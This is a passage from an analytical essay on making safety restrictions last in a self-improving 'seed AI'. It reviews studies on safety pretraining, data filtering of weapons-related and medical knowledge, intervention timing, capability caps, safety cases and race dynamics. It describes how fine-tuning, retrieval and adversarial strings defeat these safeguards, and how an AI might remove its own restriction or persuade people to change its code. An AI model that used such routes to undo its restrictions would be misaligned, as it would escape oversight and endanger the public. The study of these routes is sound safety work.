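But if people can replace a restriction, somebody may also be able to remove it. Barrett and Baum's possible culprits include a rogue member of the development team, a competing team and a misguided governing body. The system itself might also find a way to use the replacement mechanism. If there is a 20% chance that any of these defeats the restriction, the 75% falls to 60%, which is no better than a fixed rule.

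Barrett and Baum list both openness to training and goal stability, which means that the system keeps the same goals as it improves. Designers who want both have to build a system that resists changes to its goals from everyone except the right people. If the goals could never change, nobody could correct a mistake in them, but if the system were completely open to training, its safety would depend entirely on whoever was training it.

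Whether a rule should be fixed also depends on how precisely developers can state it. A rule about which cables may carry signals will probably mean the same thing in ten years, but a list of dangerous topics may need changes every few months. A system that could never drop an outdated entry might permanently lose useful abilities.

### Teaching safety from the start

Experiments on language models give some evidence about whether early restrictions last longer. Companies usually add safety training only after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would be harder to corrupt if its pretraining text included safety lessons.

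The researchers rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then used another language model to rewrite harmful passages so that readers would understand the danger or the history. For example, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the worst material into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then rewrote those dialogues as moral lessons in the style of educational websites.

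The models had 1.7 billion parameters. After pretraining, every model received ordinary safety training, and all of them then refused almost every harmful request. The differences appeared when Maini and colleagues trained the models further on school mathematics problems, which had nothing to do with safety:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training | Average score on nine ability tests |
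|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% | 42.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% | 42.7 |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% | 43.5 |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% | Not reported |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9 |

Safety training had worked on the model that learned from ordinary web text, but the mathematics training then nearly quadrupled its rate of harmful answers. Removing all the harmful text from the training data made the model less safe than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen the kind of material it was supposed to refuse.

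The researchers reduced the rate further, to 8.4%, by inserting a warning tag into harmful text during pretraining. As the finished model writes an answer, a search program considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag. When the researchers added the tag only in later training, the same method gave a rate of about 30%. This comparison is their most direct evidence for acting early.

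The average test scores hardly changed, but these models were not very capable to begin with. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, all of them scored between 27% and 29%. On the mathematics test, the score fell from 7.0% with ordinary text to 4.7% with all the safety lessons. The published scores leave out the version with warning tags, which was the safest. The experiment therefore shows that safety lessons need not make a small model noticeably worse, but it cannot show how much they would weaken a highly capable one.

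### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Designers can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous information in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed training text about biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used a harmless substitute for the most dangerous information so they could publish their models.

Their filter first searched each document for listed terms such as "pathogen". If it found at least two, it either removed the document or passed it to a classifier trained to recognise dangerous material. The strictest version removed 8.4% of the documents used in the main stage of pretraining. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

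O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Models trained on data with certain subjects filtered out did about as well as chance on questions about those subjects when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers had to design this test carefully because always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original multiple-choice version. They found no loss of unrelated abilities.

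The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens about the removed subjects, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material.

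This is strong resistance compared with other methods, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the original training text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that somebody who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think collecting good enough text would be harder for an attacker, since the dataset and tests they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make. A system that could write its own training material might not face that obstacle.

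#### Filtering single words

Removing whole documents also removes harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and wanted the models to remain good at biology. Their classifier used the surrounding text to decide what to remove, because "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program, and all of "insert the catheter" is medical, not just "catheter".

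The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering worked better on the larger ones. It made the largest model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead made it only as bad as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They were slightly worse than unfiltered models at biology but no worse at other subjects.

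The filter was also harder to undo than an attempt to erase medical knowledge after training. An attacker needed about 13 times as much medical text to restore the largest token-filtered model's ability as to restore the ability of the model with erased knowledge. However, larger filtered models needed less of this text in proportion to the computing power used in their original training. As models grow, the filter may therefore become easier to undo relative to training compute, even though it has a greater effect before an attack.

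Filtering a subject out of a model's training data can make later safety training easier. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained without medical tokens refused about twice as many medical questions as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. But the model filtered by removing whole medical documents refused non-medical questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtering also made it harder for the models to tell neurology from infectious disease, so designers who removed all of medicine might find it difficult to relax the rule later for only one of those branches.

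#### Could a seed AI learn it again?

A filter that permanently removed medical knowledge might keep a system from qualifying as superintelligent, while one that removed a few techniques for making weapons probably would not. But a seed AI would continue to learn after pretraining, and it might find the missing information on the internet or work it out from experiments.

O'Brien and colleagues ran a simple test on a model whose training data had been filtered to remove certain subjects. When they gave the model a passage containing the answer to a question on one of those subjects, it answered well despite the filtering. Circuit breaking, another defence, prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model on the removed subjects and gave it the passage.

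If a system can later learn anything it needs, filtering its training data need not prevent it from becoming superintelligent, but the system may also learn what the filter removed. This limits how useful filtering can be as a safety seed. To preserve the restriction, the designers would also have to control what the system reads and which experiments it performs.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could take advantage of this weakness by training a model without the dangerous knowledge, keeping that knowledge in a separate database, and letting the model use the database only when working for trusted users. The company could then change who has access without retraining the model.

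#### Why did removing harmful text backfire?

Removing harmful training text made Maini and colleagues' model less safe but O'Brien and colleagues' model safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the first team was trying to change its model's behaviour and the second its model's knowledge. A model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, and it can learn them only from a small part of the training text. It needs no rare facts to be rude or agree to a harmful request, so it can pick up those habits from almost any text.

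The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that these models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. The benefit of early training in good behaviour may therefore depend on how someone later tries to undo it.

Many restrictions on a seed AI would concern behaviour. Designers might filter out details of particular computer vulnerabilities, but the AI can develop a tendency to look for ways round obstacles by learning to solve almost any problem.

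### Starting the lessons later

Maini and colleagues added their safety lessons from the beginning of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a later start would work better. They used models of the same size and the same kinds of lessons, and introduced the lessons at the start, after 20% of the 600 billion tokens, after 60%, or not at all. Until the lessons began, the models learned only from safe text.

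The best time to start the safety lessons depended on how the researchers generated the answers. With ordinary methods, the models that began the lessons after 20% or 60% of pretraining were usually the safest. After further training on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. But when the researchers used the search program that avoids the warning tag, starting from the beginning of pretraining was best. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a basic understanding of language before it can learn more than superficial rules about safety, and that the tag works better if the model has longer to associate it with harmful text.

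The results were different for deliberate attacks. Sam and colleagues used a program to find strings of text that would make each model comply with harmful requests. With the tag-based search, models that began the lessons after 20% or 60% of pretraining resisted these attacks much better than one that began immediately. The timing made no noticeable difference with ordinary methods. The best time to begin the lessons for everyday requests may therefore not be the best time for resisting attacks.

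Starting early did not reduce the models' scores on tests of general ability:

| Lessons began after | Average on seven tests | Trivia questions | Average on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of pretraining | 37.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 40.5% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 41.1% |

Sam and colleagues suggest that the model that started immediately did slightly better because the rewritten passages were good training material. Most of its advantage came from trivia questions. On the other six tests, the averages differed by less than one percentage point.

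Models that started safety lessons earlier also received more of them, so the experiment does not completely separate timing from quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that more lessons did not always make a model safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own. They could have separated the two by giving every model the same number of lessons at different times.

The late starters were also restricted from the beginning, because they saw only safe text until their lessons began. The results therefore support teaching a model about harmful material after it has learned from safe material. They do not show that designers can let a model learn from everything and add restrictions later.

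All of these models learned from text that people had chosen, and none could change its own training. A seed AI might learn so much after pretraining that it would no longer matter whether the restriction was introduced 0% or 20% of the way through pretraining.

### Designs that stop short of superintelligence

Designers who doubt that any early restriction will last as a system improves could try to stop the system from improving. Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose limits to keep an AI at or below the human level. Its working memory would hold only two or three items at a time, and it would process images no faster than a person. The designers would also forbid it to rewrite its own code, and might encrypt the code to make rewriting it harder.

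Trazzi and Yampolskiy also suggest giving the AI some human biases, such as the planning fallacy, which leads people to underestimate how long a project will take. They hope an AI with this bias would fail to plan a takeover. But it might also plan its ordinary work badly, or overlook the time needed for a safety check. They recommend caution because some of the biases could lead to irrational behaviour.

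Their limit on storage shows how hard it is to choose a number in advance. They consider more than 10 gigabytes unsafe, because the AI could then keep a copy of roughly the whole of English Wikipedia, and they would prefer a limit about a thousand times lower. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* need about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but only about 7 at one byte per parameter, which is within the 10-gigabyte limit. Storing information more efficiently can therefore make a fixed limit less restrictive.

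Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that a human-level AI would not be clever enough to manipulate people into changing its code. That seems too confident, because people of ordinary intelligence often persuade others to break rules. Limiting each AI also does not limit the number of copies. Bostrom counts a large group of lesser minds as a possible form of superintelligence, so a thousand limited AIs working together might exceed a limit that each of them stayed within.

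Trazzi and Yampolskiy admit that nobody could build a safe superintelligence from their design. They also doubt whether an AI could have general intelligence under such heavy constraints, and warn that a ban on self-improvement might conflict with corrigibility. If the design worked, people would get a useful assistant and more time to study AI safety. They could still build a superintelligence later, but they would need a different way to make it safe.

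### Checking a restriction before the next stage

Developers could also make each further stage of training depend on evidence that the current restrictions work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues discuss safety cases based on a system's inability to cause the harm in question. If many different attacks fail to bring out a dangerous ability, that is evidence that the model lacks it.

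The evidence can never be complete, because someone might invent a better attack. O'Brien and colleagues say that tests like theirs show only a minimum for how badly a model could behave. An argument from inability can also become outdated, because a model that fails every test might pass them later if its operators connect it to a search engine. Each improvement to a seed AI could have the same effect, so its developers would need a new safety case after every substantial change, which they would not have time to write in a hard takeoff.

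### Competition and small costs

A company may know when to build in a restriction and still leave it out because a competitor might gain an advantage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if it is simple to add and takes away little general ability. Its own method adds artificial training text meant to make a model better behaved, and the paper describes the effect on general ability as marginal.

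In a close race, even a short delay can matter. Suppose two companies are equally likely to build the first superintelligence, and the gap between their finishing dates is equally likely to be any length up to ten weeks. If one company adopts a restriction that delays it by a week, its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to 45%. If the gap can be at most two weeks, the same delay reduces its chance to 25%.

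If both companies adopt the restriction, each still has a 50% chance of winning the race, and the winning system is safer. But each company can improve its own chances by dropping the restriction, whatever its rival does. If both drop it, neither gains an advantage and both lose the protection. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice for itself leads to a worse result for both. A company that cares enough about the danger might keep the restriction anyway, but only if it believes the extra safety outweighs the greater chance that a less careful rival will win.

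Competition also affects which restrictions are likely to last. A company can switch off a filter on a model's answers in a few minutes. To restore knowledge that it left out of the training text, it would have to train the model again or collect a large amount of new material, so this restriction is harder to abandon in a hurry near the end of a race with competitors. However, the company will choose new training text for its next model and can include the missing knowledge then.

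Barrett and Baum note that a race between developers is one reason they might prefer to launch without waiting for a mathematical proof. They suggest review boards that could require every project to use some form of containment, so that no company would fall behind by using it. But a board may have no power over projects in another country without a treaty, and any board could miss a secret project.
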